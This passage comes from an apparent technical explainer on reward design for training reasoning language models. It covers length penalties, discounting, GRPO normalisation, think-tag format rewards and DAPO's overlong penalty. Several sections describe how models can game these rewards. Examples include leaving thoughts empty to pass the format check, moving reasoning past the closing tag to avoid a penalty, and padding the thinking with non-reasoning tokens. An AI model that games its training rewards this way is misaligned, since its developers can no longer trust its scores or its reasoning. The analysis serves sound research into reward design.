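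$$p(L)\,(1-\lambda L).$$

At the higher penalty of 0.0001 per token, the hard problem now gets about 4,300 tokens and 42% accuracy, up from 1,800 tokens and 20%. Long failed attempts are no longer penalised, so a difficult problem is always worth some effort. With $\tau=20{,}000$, where the ungated penalty favours an empty response, gating gives about 4,700 tokens and 21% accuracy.

With gating, the model uses about 3,000 tokens on the easy problem and reaches 78% accuracy, instead of 3,200 tokens and 80%. This is because each further token makes a correct answer more likely, and correct answers incur the length penalty.

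With gating, every correct answer under 10,000 tokens outscores every wrong one in this example. Accuracy on the hard problem is still far below the 92% that the lower penalty allows, because training maximises the average reward over attempts. Suppose a model can answer in 1,000 tokens and be right 80% of the time, or in 4,000 tokens and be right 95% of the time. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the quick method earns $0.8\times0.9=0.72$ on average and the careful one earns $0.95\times0.6=0.57$, so training favours the quick method even though it is wrong more often.

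Discounting the reward for a correct answer is a form of gating. Ayoub and colleagues show that for $\gamma$ near 1 the discounted objective is approximately $p\,(1-(1-\gamma)(L-1))$, where $L$ is the average length of a successful response. The approximation gets worse as responses get longer, because a discounted reward shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative. In the worked model, a discount of 0.9999 per token leads to about 6,500 tokens and 56% accuracy on the hard problem.

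Under GRPO, gating also matters when every answer in a group is wrong. An ungated penalty is then the only training signal, as it is in all-correct groups, so the update favours the shortest wrong answer however small $\lambda$ is. With gating, the group provides no training signal.

### The same penalty from an early and a late checkpoint

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) found that the same length penalty worked or failed depending on when they introduced it. The model had to output the product of 15 numbers, each +1 or −1, a task known as parity. This is very hard for neural networks to learn to do in a single step, but easy if they multiply in one number at a time and write down each running product.

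They trained small transformers from scratch on a mixture of three kinds of example. One in ten showed all the running products, which takes 15 tokens. Another one in ten skipped every other product, which takes 8. The rest gave only the answer. The model learned the full chains early in this pretraining and the medium-length ones much later. It never learned to produce the bare answer correctly and guessed instead. The accuracy of its sampled responses therefore rose in stages, from 50% to 55% and then to 60%.

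They then switched to reinforcement learning with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. The reward was 1 for a correct final token and 0 otherwise. In the penalised runs they subtracted

$$0.4\times\frac{\text{response length}}{15}.$$

The runs without a penalty started from checkpoints at 5,000 and 50,000 pretraining iterations.

| Starting checkpoint | Correctness reward only | With the length penalty |
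|---|---|---|
| Early | Solves the task, with almost only full-length chains | Training fails |
| Late | Solves the task, with full and medium-length chains | Solves the task, with short responses |

The best policy states the product at once and earns about 0.97. It is the same in both penalised runs, since the reward is the same, and it is also optimal without the penalty. A correct 15-token response earns 0.6 and a wrong response earns less than 0, so over all possible policies the penalty only breaks ties between equally accurate ones. Tsilivis and colleagues point out that even a shallow transformer could represent the best policy. But the number of examples needed to learn it becomes impractically large as the inputs get longer, so in practice training has to build on the chains the model can already write.

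They attribute the failure to the early model not having learned the medium-length chains. A one-token guess is right half the time. The length penalty for a full chain is 0.37 larger than for a guess, so a full chain has to be right more than 87% of the time to earn a higher average reward. For a medium-length chain, the penalty is only 0.19 larger and the threshold is 69%. The early model had only the full chain, which left less room for error. Still, a full chain that was always right would earn 0.6, against an average of 0.47 for guessing, so the expected rewards alone don't explain why training failed.

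This is a toy task with a single penalty weight, so it doesn't show where the threshold would be for a large language model. It does show that a developer who adds a length penalty needs to check both the optimum and whether the model can already reason correctly in fewer steps. Ayoub and colleagues warn of a similar failure, in which a model under a discount learns to stop early and forgets how to reason. They limit how far the policy can move from a recent copy of itself, so that it changes gradually.

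### Length incentives that come with discounting

A discount factor below 1, which is standard in other kinds of reinforcement learning, creates a length incentive even when the reward has no length term. The effect depends on how the task reward scores wrong answers. If they earn 0, discounting leaves them at 0 and favours short correct answers. If they earn −1, discounting shrinks the penalty as the response gets longer, which favours longer wrong answers.

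The four responses from the earlier example show how large this effect can be. With $\gamma=0.9999$ applied to every token, the correct responses A and B earn 0.67 and 0.16. The short wrong response C earns −0.90, and D, which ran to the cap without answering, earns −0.13. A model that is unlikely to solve the problem now does best by writing until the cap. Without discounting, GRPO behaves the same whether a wrong answer earns 0 or −1, but with discounting the choice matters a lot.

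Discounting can also apply to other rewards. Ayoub and colleagues leave their format reward undiscounted, but they note that popular training software, including ByteDance's verl library, discounts every reward, so a format bonus also rewards finishing quickly. They also found that discounting the whole response, instead of just the reasoning, lowered accuracy on grade-school maths by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out the tags that the checker needed, or dropped zeros from large numbers.

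### Length incentives that come with averaging over tokens

GRPO divides by response length, so the optimiser works as if the reward were the advantage divided by the length. Liu and colleagues blame this for short correct answers and long wrong ones. Unlike a deliberate length penalty, this incentive disappears once the model always answers correctly, because every advantage is then zero. The division changes the path that training takes but not the optimal policies.

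Liu and colleagues call their corrected version Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". Its code replaces the response length with a constant, such as the token budget. They compared it with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Responses got longer under both methods as the reward rose, but only under GRPO did they keep getting longer after the reward had begun to level off. Wrong answers ended up much shorter under Dr. GRPO.

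They found the same division by length in all five open-source implementations of proximal policy optimisation that they checked, although the method's published formula doesn't include it. This division predates GRPO. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

Other work supports the mechanism but differs on the size of its effect. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and wrong responses than when it used only correct ones, which fits the idea that wrong answers drive the growth. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) finds the effect minor in GRPO, where correct and wrong responses roughly balance, but stronger in GSPO, a variant that accepts or discards each response's update as a whole. Correct responses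 dominate the updates that remain in GSPO, so the same division that can lengthen responses in another algorithm steadily shortens them.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* finds that wrong responses tend to be longer than correct ones when a small model is trained with GRPO's averaging. The averaging may not be the cause, because Fatemi and colleagues found the same pattern in models that had not been trained to write long reasoning. For example, Microsoft's Phi-4 averaged 1,107 tokens for wrong answers on the 500 maths problems and 529 for correct ones.

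Responses can also get longer because longer ones are more often correct. In the parity task, a response with the full chain is always correct, while a bare guess is right half the time. Each round of training on correct responses therefore doubles the odds of a full chain. If 10% of responses have one at the start, the share rises to 18%, 31% and then 47% over three rounds, without any averaging bias. Either explanation could therefore account for growth in length during training, and only a comparison like the one with Dr. GRPO can distinguish them.

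Fatemi and colleagues reject Liu and colleagues' explanation because a longer response adds terms to the sum as well as increasing the divisor. They look at the stop token instead. If a response has a negative advantage, the update makes the model less likely to stop where it did, but it also lowers the probability of every other token in the response, including the ones that made it long. When they compare two correct responses, the shorter one gets the larger update mainly because of the ratio between the two lengths. That ratio comes from the division by length that Liu and colleagues want to remove, so the two accounts are closer than the dispute suggests.

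They also analyse proximal policy optimisation, which passes the final reward back through the response with a decay, often 0.95 per token, so nearly all of it lands on the last hundred tokens. The decay weights add up to about 20. If the final reward is 0.5 below the model's value estimate, and intermediate errors are small, the average advantage per token is $-0.5\times20/1{,}000=-0.01$ for a 1,000-token response and −0.001 for a 10,000-token one. Training therefore pushes the model away from long failures less strongly than from short ones, and towards short successes more strongly than towards long ones.

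To test this, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response received a reward of −0.5. The loss fell as responses grew longer. But the formula gives longer responses a smaller loss regardless of why they are longer, so this correlation doesn't establish what lengthened them. Their other experiments are more persuasive. On three sets of four problems that the model could sometimes solve, accuracy rose and responses got shorter under both algorithms. After further training on eight maths problems, with no length term in the reward, the same model's average response across four benchmarks fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119. The choice of training problems can therefore also act as a length incentive.

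A term that keeps the model close to its starting point can also change the outcome. Developers often add a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. When Fatemi and colleagues trained with GRPO on four unsolvable problems, every group had equal rewards, so this penalty was the only thing left to optimise. The model was soon writing fewer than 80 tokens per response, probably because the penalty adds up over fewer tokens in a short response.

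## Rewards for putting reasoning between tags

A format reward usually requires the model to put its chain of thought between a pair of think tags and then give an answer. The reward's effect on training depends on its size relative to the task reward and on how often the model already writes the tags.

### How a format check works

A typical check goes through the response in this order:

1. Find the opening think tag at the start of the response, and fail the response if it is missing.
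2. Find the closing think tag somewhere after it.
3. Count the tags, and fail the response if either one appears more than once.
4. Look after the closing tag for a final answer, in its own tags or in a box, and fail the response if there is nothing to extract.

Developers can write the whole format check as one regular expression, a pattern that a program matches against text. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Think or Not?* that task rewards differ between projects while the format reward stays the same.

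A response that reaches the length cap while still reasoning fails at step 2 because it has no closing tag. A format reward therefore also slightly penalizes truncation, even if the developer didn't intend it to.

### The rewards in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The introduction of *DeepSeek-R1* describes the reward as based solely on whether the final answer is correct. The section on reward design then adds a second term,

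$$\text{Reward}_{\text{rule}}=\text{Reward}_{\text{acc}}+\text{Reward}_{\text{format}},$$

and states that the two have the same weight. DeepSeek gives interpretability as the purpose of the format term: the tags mark off the model's thinking and make it easier to analyse later. (How far a reader can rely on the tagged text is a separate question.) The company limited its demands to structure on purpose, so that it could observe how the reasoning developed without steering its content.

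The reward for a correct answer relative to the reward for a pair of tags depends on both the weight of each term and the values it can take. Two developers who both report equal weights may therefore be training models on different objectives.

### When a wrong answer with tags gains on a correct one without them

This example reuses the four responses from the earlier one, but now only C, the short wrong answer, passes the format check. The program can still find and grade the answers in A and B. The table gives each response's total reward, with its group-relative advantage in brackets. The last column uses a format reward on the same scale as the task reward, +1 for passing the check and −1 for failing it.

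| Response | Answer | Format check | Bonus of 0.1 | Bonus of 1 | Format reward of ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | fails | 1.0 (+1.00) | 1 (+0.90) | 0 (+0.58) |
| B | correct | fails | 1.0 (+1.00) | 1 (+0.90) | 0 (+0.58) |
| C | wrong | passes | −0.9 (−0.95) | 0 (−0.30) | 0 (+0.58) |
| D | wrong | fails | −1.0 (−1.05) | −1 (−1.51) | −2 (−1.73) |

The bonus of 0.1 hardly changes anything. A bonus of 1 equals the reward for a correct answer, but C still scores lower than A and B because a correct answer earns 2 more than a wrong one. In the last column, following the format also earns 2 more than not following it, so C ties with the correct answers and the update reinforces all three equally. The same tie occurs if each reward is either 0 or 1.

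C's advantage is positive once its reward exceeds the group's mean, which in this group requires a bonus of more than 4/3. With a bonus of 1.5, for example, the update makes C more likely even though its reward is still lower than A's and B's.

The same trade can occur on average if the model reasons better without the tags. Let the model be right with probability $q_f$ when it follows the format and $q_u$ when it doesn't, and let $b$ be the bonus. With a task reward of ±1, following the format earns more whenever

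$$q_u-q_f<\frac{b}{2}.$$

A bonus of 0.1 for using the tags can offset a loss of up to 5 percentage points of accuracy, and a bonus of 1 can offset up to 50. With the ±1 format reward, using the tags yields a higher average reward as long as it lowers accuracy by less than 100 points.

A model that can write the tags and still solve the problem doesn't have to give up accuracy to earn the format reward. Its best response is correct and has the tags, so the bonus only affects the ranking of equally correct responses. Problems arise earlier in training, when the model is still bad at either the format or the task. If every response in a group is wrong, only the format reward distinguishes them, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of the reward's size. For example, if only one of 16 wrong responses has the tags, its advantage is about +3.87, whether the bonus is 0.1 or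 1.

### Empty thoughts

The check doesn't look at what is between the tags. Two newline characters pass as easily as ten pages of algebra.

Wang, Lin and colleagues used this to train vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to skip their reasoning when they can. Their method, TON (for "Think-or-Not"), first fine-tunes the model on example responses in which a random half of the thoughts have been replaced with two newlines. It then trains the model with GRPO, using a task reward and a format reward but no length term. An empty thought satisfies the format, so whether or not the model thinks, its total reward depends only on whether it gets the task right.

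They compared TON with plain GRPO on counting objects in pictures and on middle-school geometry, using models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Task and model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, TON | Tokens, GRPO | Tokens, TON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, 3B | 93.5% | 98.5% | 227 | 28 |
| Geometry, 3B | 37% | 51% | 272 | 96 |
| Geometry, 7B | 44% | 61% | 1,069 | 112 |

The share of empty thoughts increased over training along with the reward, even though the reward had no term for length. One reason may be that the reasoning often did not help. In a separate test on operating a smartphone, a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model got 52.1% of the answers right both with and without thinking, and another 14.5% right only without it. GRPO's division by response length, which favours short correct answers, may also have contributed.

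The token savings are large enough to be convincing, but the accuracy gains are harder to interpret. On counting and geometry, TON had a fine-tuning stage that the plain GRPO runs lacked, and some of the gain could come from this extra training. The model wrote the thoughts for that stage itself, from prompts that included the correct answer.

A model probably won't learn to leave its thoughts empty from a format reward alone. When Wang, Lin and colleagues told the model to skip reasoning on easy questions, it still wrote full thoughts. GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model already sometimes produces, so they needed the fine-tuning stage.

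### Reasoning after the closing tag

The check doesn't limit what the model writes after the closing tag either, as long as there is an answer to extract. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a case where reasoning after the closing tag grew, using Qwen3, a family of models with two modes. In think mode, the model writes its reasoning between think tags and then answers. In no-think mode, the prompt contains an empty pair of think tags, and the model writes its response after them.

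They trained three sizes of Qwen3 in no-think mode, with GRPO and a reward for correctness only. A format reward would have made little difference, since the prompt supplies both tags. They then tested the models on 90 problems from the AIME, with two attempts at each. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model were as follows:

| | No-think, before training | No-think, after training | Original model in think mode |
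|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% | 43% | 74% |
| Average length in tokens | 2,700 | 7,200 | 16,000–18,000 |
| Reflection words per response | 1.3 | 13.0 | about 120–130 |

Reflection words are expressions such as "wait" and "let me check". The last two figures in the think-mode column cover all three model sizes. The trained model was evidently reasoning at length in the part of the response meant for the answer. To measure how closely the responses resembled think mode, Zhu and colleagues calculated how much more probable each response was under the original model after an open think tag than after an empty pair of tags. The trained model's responses scored higher than the original no-think responses in 94% of comparisons.

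The model could have learned something new that looks like its think mode, so the resemblance doesn't prove that it was drawing on that mode. Two of their interventions are better evidence. In the first, they multiplied the change that training had made to the model's weights. At three times the original change, 51% of responses contained a closing think tag with no matching opening tag, usually about nine tenths of the way through, where the tag also appears in think mode. The original model had not written one in any of 1,260 no-think responses, and the reward did not favor writing one. Accuracy under this kind of scaling reached 72%, close to the 74% of think mode.

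Second, Zhu and colleagues identified a small part of the model's internal activity that differs between the two modes. While the trained model generated text, they reset this part to its values in the original model, and 75% of the accuracy gain disappeared. They conclude that the improvement came largely from reactivating reasoning the model could already do, which they call thinking leakage.

The tags in this case controlled where the reasoning appeared but not whether it took place. A correctness reward gives the model a reason to work the problem out, and if it can't do that between the tags, it can do it in the answer.

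### Strict formats and weak base models

Developers often start reinforcement learning from a base model, which has been pretrained but not yet taught to follow instructions. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, trained ten base models this way and advise against strict format rewards. They report that requiring a particular format, such as a box around the answer, discourages exploration, lowers the model's final performance and often leads to overthinking. The effect was worst in models that initially followed instructions poorly.

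A format requirement can deprive a weak model of useful feedback. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts and uses the required format in 30%, independently of each other. If only correct, formatted answers earn the reward, the share of attempts rewarded falls from 20% to 6%. With eight attempts per problem, the number Zeng and colleagues used, the chance that at least one is rewarded falls from 83% to 39%, so in 61% of these groups of eight, no correct reasoning is reinforced.

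Their own reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with nothing for format. Average scores across a set of mathematics benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and from 11.3% to 29.2% for DeepSeek-Math-7B, so these models didn't need a format reward to improve. Mistral-7B also improved, from 5.3% to 18.6%, but its responses turned into incoherent passages in mixed languages, many of which ran until they were cut off. A think-tag reward wouldn't have prevented this, because nonsense between tags passes the check.

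*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) also leaves out the format reward, but its checker looks for the answer only between answer tags, so a correct answer anywhere else earns a task reward of 0. By the calculation above, this should be risky, yet the base model learned the format early in training without trouble. This was easier because, with the right prompt, the model already produced well-formatted responses most of the time. The two projects' results are consistent if success depends on how often the model gets the format right before training begins. A developer can measure this with a few hundred samples, and a better prompt may help more than a format bonus.

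The evidence in *SimpleRL-Zoo* is about boxed answers. The result may also apply to think tags, because they require a weak model to meet a similar demand, but this is an inference.

### Training on format alone

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues removed correctness from the reward. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math models still made significant gains on standard benchmarks when rewards were random, based only on format, or given for incorrect answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable reward checkers, reports that random rewards improved the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded.

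Gains from a format-only reward are easier to explain than gains from a random one. Random rewards are unrelated to the responses, so on average their advantages push the model in no particular direction, and any gain has to come from something else in the algorithm. A format reward pushes the model towards responses that the grader can read. If a model can already solve many of the problems but puts its answers where the grader doesn't find them, training on format will raise its measured accuracy without teaching it any mathematics.

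*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) presents evidence that something like this accounts for much of the gain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B does worse when its question is wrapped in a chat template, the fixed text that marks out a conversation, because it had not trained with one. Reinforcement learning mostly raised its accuracy to what it could already score without the template. Format training also has less to gain when the grader is more forgiving. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes an example in Qwen2.5-Math's evaluation code. If the right answer is a letter from A to E and the program has extracted something else, it goes back and reads a letter from the text.

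The result depends heavily on the model family. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and that Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release. *Reasoning or Memorization?* repeated the MATH-500 experiment and found little effect or some harm for a Llama model. It also found only marginal gains for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This fits the format explanation, since that model had less to learn about templates.

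Memorised test questions are another possible cause. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from memory when given the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, which counts format-only rewards as spurious, proposes that training on them switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Other explanations involve clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) says that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how spread out the model's probabilities are. *Checking the Checkers*, which treats the question as open, also cites work that attributes gains outside the Qwen family to the strength of the model.

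A developer who trains a base model with rewards for correctness and for using think tags will see accuracy rise, but part of the rise may come from the format. A baseline run with only the format reward would show how much.

### A reward for staying in one language

DeepSeek-R1's language-consistency reward applies to the text between the tags. It is the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language, and DeepSeek added it directly to the final reward for both reasoning problems and general prompts. A chain of thought with 5% of its words in the wrong language loses 0.05, and one entirely in the wrong language loses 1. The language reward doesn't depend on correctness, so a wrong answer still gets the full amount if its chain of thought is entirely in the target language.

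DeepSeek tested the language reward by training a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with and without it. The curves are in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version of the work published in *Nature*. Language consistency declined steadily over some 5,000 training steps without the reward and stayed stable with it. Accuracy on the AIME was comparable in the two runs, but accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, was slightly lower with the reward.

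DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer text they can read. Few developers state so plainly that they accepted lower accuracy for something else. The size of the loss in DeepSeek-R1 is unknown, since the comparison used a model about a hundredth of its size. The experiment also doesn't show why accuracy fell. Mixing languages may help the model solve programming problems, or the extra term may have added noise to the rewards.

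### Which tokens a length penalty counts

Once tags divide the response into two parts, a developer can apply other rewards to just one of them. In DeepSeek-R1's later training, a neural network scored the helpfulness of only the final summary, so that this reward would interfere less with the reasoning. A second network scored the safety of the whole response.

The same choice arises with length penalties. Suppose a developer subtracts 0.00005 from the reward for each token between the think tags, but not for tokens outside them. A model that moves 3,000 tokens of reasoning past the closing tag avoids a penalty of 0.15 and can still reach the same answer. The Qwen3 results suggest that models can reason quite well after the closing tag. If the penalty applied to total length, moving the reasoning would not reduce it.

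A penalty can also compare the length of the thinking with the length of the answer. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), a Tencent team unrelated to the one behind *SimpleRL-Zoo*, trained Qwen3 base models on mathematics and science problems mixed with general requests such as writing tasks. General requests have no answer to check, so a neural network scored the responses from −5 to 5. Such networks tend to favour long answers. During training, the text in the answer tags grew rapidly while the thinking stayed about the same length. All of these responses could pass the format check, and the format bonus of 0.5 did not encourage more thinking.

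The Tencent team therefore penalised the answer for being much longer than the thinking. If $y$ is the answer's length minus the length of the thinking, in tokens, the penalty is

$$\begin{cases}0 & y\le 512\\[2pt] -\dfrac{y-512}{1{,}536} & 512<y\le 2{,}048\\[4pt] -1 & y>2{,}048,\end{cases}$$

and it enters the total reward with a weight of 2. A further penalty applies to answers of more than 1,024 tokens. In an otherwise similar run with both penalties, thinking and answers grew together, and the answers ended up shorter than before.

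This length penalty can reward a longer response. If a model writes a 1,500-token answer after 300 tokens of thinking, the difference is 1,200, so the first penalty is about −0.45, or −0.90 with the weight. The model can shorten its answer, or it can avoid the penalty entirely by writing another 688 tokens between the thinking tags, even if they contain no reasoning.

The team interprets the longer thinking as a sign that the model had begun to deliberate on general requests. But the training directly rewards longer thinking, and the team compared only lengths, not response quality, with and without the penalties. In another experiment, they trained on general requests alone, with the penalty still in place, and both the thinking and the answers suddenly became much longer after about 50 steps. They judged the added length to be padding without substantive reasoning and stopped the run at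 around step 150. Mixing in problems with checkable answers kept the growth gradual.

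## Penalties near a maximum length

The length cap penalises long responses even if the reward has no length term. If a model needs 30,000 tokens to solve a problem and the cap is 20,480, its response is truncated and receives a reward of −1. Training therefore maximises accuracy within the cap, and a policy that would always reach the right answer is no longer optimal if its responses are too long to finish within the cap.

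Developers accept this because long responses take a lot of time and compute to generate. Training usually has to wait until every response in a batch is complete, so a few very long ones hold up the rest. In *UloRL*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) still needed a cap, but they raised it to about 128,000 tokens by generating responses in segments and carrying unfinished ones over to the next training step. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, using four segments roughly doubled the training speed.

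The cap mostly affects hard problems. *InftyThink+* (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with limits from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Even with the highest limits, the model failed to finish some AIME problems, apparently because it stopped making progress and repeated itself. Truncated responses therefore include both sound solutions that needed more room and loops that might never have ended. The best way to treat them depends partly on which kind is more common.

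### Four ways to treat a truncated response

- **Count it as wrong.** The response gets the same task reward as a wrong answer.
- **Mask it.** The optimiser leaves the response's tokens out of the update. *DAPO* calls this overlong filtering.
- **Penalise length gradually.** The reward starts to fall some way before the cap and is lowest at the cap.
- **Interrupt it.** The training code stops the chain of thought, adds a phrase that tells the model to answer, and grades the answer that follows.

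The table gives the group-relative advantages of the four responses from the earlier example under each treatment. Response A is correct and 4,000 tokens long, B is correct at 18,432, C is wrong at 1,000, and D reaches the cap of 20,480 without an answer.

| Treatment | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Mask | +0.71 | +0.71 | −1.41 | no update |
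| Gradual penalty (DAPO's settings) | +1.15 | +0.73 | −0.52 | −1.36 |
| Interrupt, and D then answers correctly | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 |

If truncated responses count as wrong, even a doubtful answer before the cap has a higher expected reward than none. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, a guess with a 10% chance of being right receives −0.8 on average, while a truncated response receives −1. The reward gives the model no incentive to stop any earlier, since a wrong answer receives the same reward at 1,000 tokens as at 20,000.

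Masking removes the pressure to finish. The row in the table leaves D out of both the update and the group's mean and standard deviation. (If the code keeps D's −1 in those statistics, the other three advantages stay at +1, +1 and −1.) Either way, D has no direct effect on the model, as if its advantage were 0, while a wrong answer has a negative advantage. Suppose the model gets a question right in 10% of its finished attempts, but one attempt has gone so badly that its chance is only 2%. Finishing that attempt gives a negative advantage on average, so running on to the cap is better. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, the update raises accuracy *among finished responses*, which a model can improve by finishing only the attempts that go well. Masking therefore spares responses stuck in loops as well as sound reasoning that ran out of room.

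An interruption changes how the response continues but not the reward function. A chain of thought that runs past the limit can still earn the full task reward, so the model isn't penalised for the extra length. It learns to give the best answer it can from unfinished reasoning. If D's forced answer is right, the update reinforces all of D's reasoning before the interruption, including any detours.

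### DAPO's soft overlong penalty

For a response $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, *DAPO* adds the following term to the task reward:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y)=\begin{cases}0 & |y|\le L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}\\[3pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}})-|y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}<|y|\le L_{\max}\\[6pt] -1 & |y|>L_{\max}\end{cases}$$

Here $L_{\max}$ is the cap of 20,480 tokens, and $L_{\text{cache}}$ is the length of the buffer before it, 4,096 tokens. The penalty therefore starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches −1 at the cap. The last case never applies because generation stops at the cap.

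A and C keep their rewards of +1 and −1, as in the earlier example, while B's falls to +0.5 and D's to −2. The mean of these four rewards is −0.375 and the standard deviation is about 1.19, which gives the advantages in the table. The advantage of C, a short wrong answer, rises from −1 to −0.52 even though its reward is unchanged, because D's reward is now so much lower.

With DAPO's task reward of +1 or −1, a correct answer within the cap still earns more than any wrong one. The lowest reward for a correct answer is 0, when it ends exactly at the cap, and the highest reward for a wrong answer is −1. But if a developer uses the same penalty with a task reward of 1 or 0, a correct answer at the cap earns 0, the same as a short wrong one.

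Under DAPO's penalty, a wrong answer scores −2 at the cap and −1 at 16,384 tokens, where the buffer begins. Stopping even earlier doesn't raise the score. On a problem that the model can't solve, an ordinary per-token penalty favours giving up at once, while DAPO's only favours giving up before the buffer.

Inside the buffer, each token lowers the reward by about 0.00024, nearly five times the per-token penalty of 0.00005 in the earlier example. Another 1,000 tokens of reasoning lower it by 0.24, so they must raise the chance of a correct answer by about 12 percentage points to make up for the penalty. Under a plain cap, any improvement in that chance would justify the extra tokens, provided that the model still finished within the cap.

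DAPO discards groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong, even if the length penalty gives those responses different total rewards, so the penalty is never a group's only source of training signal.

### Stability as the purpose

DAPO's penalty is meant to reduce noise in the reward, not to shorten responses. The paper describes growth in response length as useful because it gives the model more room to explore complex reasoning, and DAPO's settings apply no length penalty until a response exceeds 16,384 tokens.

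Any reduction in noise from the soft penalty has to come from a change in the model's behaviour, because the drop in reward at the cap stays the same size. Under a plain cap, a correct response that ends just in time earns +1, and one that needs a few more tokens earns −1. With the soft penalty, the same two responses earn about 0 and −2, so the drop is still 2 points and a sound solution that runs out of room scores lower. However, the penalty gives the model an incentive to finish before the buffer, so fewer responses end close to the cap, where a small difference in length decides the reward.

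*DAPO* first tested masking and reports that it made training much more stable and improved performance. The team then added its other changes one at a time. The table gives the accuracy of a model trained from Qwen2.5-32B on the 2024 AIME, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

| Configuration | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + overlong filtering | 36% |
| + looser upper clipping limit | 38% |
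| + soft overlong penalty | 41% |
| + averaging over all tokens in the group | 42% |
| + discarding all-correct and all-wrong groups | 50% |

The soft penalty appears to add 3 points, about the value of one AIME problem. But each row includes all the changes above it, so the penalty might add more or less at a different place in the sequence. For example, at that stage the code still used GRPO's division by response length. In the next row, every token in the group has equal weight. D has 47% of the tokens in the example, so its penalty would then have a much larger effect.

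The table also doesn't show whether the soft penalty was added to the filtering or replaced it. If the code still masked truncated responses, D's −2 would have had no direct effect on the model, and the penalty would have acted mainly on finished responses inside the buffer. If the penalty replaced the filtering, the 3-point gain is the penalty's benefit minus the loss from removing the filtering. In either case, the 3-point difference is weak evidence, because the table gives only one figure per configuration and no measure of variation between training runs. The 6-point gain from filtering is larger and comes from a direct comparison with plain GRPO, so it is stronger evidence.

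### Results outside DAPO's setting

He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, tested both techniques on CountDown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with the rest of DAPO's method and filtering, the soft penalty or neither. Neither technique helped. Filtering led to the longest responses, which they attribute to the lack of a penalty for overlong ones. The soft penalty led to the shortest, which they argue limited exploration and performance.

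Their soft penalty was much harsher than DAPO's. They used a buffer of 2,048 tokens, apparently under their standard cap of 3,072, so the penalty would have started at 1,024 tokens and covered two thirds of the permitted length. Their task reward was also 1 or 0, which made the gap between right and wrong answers half of DAPO's. A correct answer of 2,048 tokens would have earned only 0.5, and a correct answer at the cap would have earned the same as a short wrong one. In effect, they tested a strong general length penalty, so their poor result is weak evidence against a narrow buffer near a distant cap.

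He et al. propose a different remedy. They show that the noise in a response's contribution to the update grows roughly in proportion to its length, so a few overlong responses can dominate. Their method weights each response by the inverse of its length and rescales the weights to a constant total. In the example, D's share of the token weight falls from 47% to 25%. Combined with the rest of DAPO, the method raised accuracy on CountDown after 1,000 steps from 86.6% to about 91%. Within a group, though, the relative weights are the same as in GRPO, so the method may bring back GRPO's tendency to favour short correct answers and long wrong ones.

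Du and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with caps of up to 128,000 tokens and also found that filtering made responses grow rapidly. Counting truncated responses as wrong worked about as well as the soft penalty, so they chose it as the simpler rule. They report these comparisons without figures, but filtering lengthened responses in two very different settings, as one would expect if reaching the cap is better for the model than giving a wrong answer.

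DAPO's gain from filtering is consistent with this. Its team was training a base model that had to write longer responses before it could solve competition problems, and penalising every truncated attempt may have slowed that growth in length. Du and colleagues started with a model that already wrote very long responses, so additional length was more likely to be wasted.

### Interruptions compared with a penalty

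*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest comparison of interruptions with a length penalty. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a method they call ScaleRL. They interrupted the model's reasoning at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens by adding a phrase beginning "Okay, time is up" and closing the think tags. They varied the point so the model would learn to cope with different limits.

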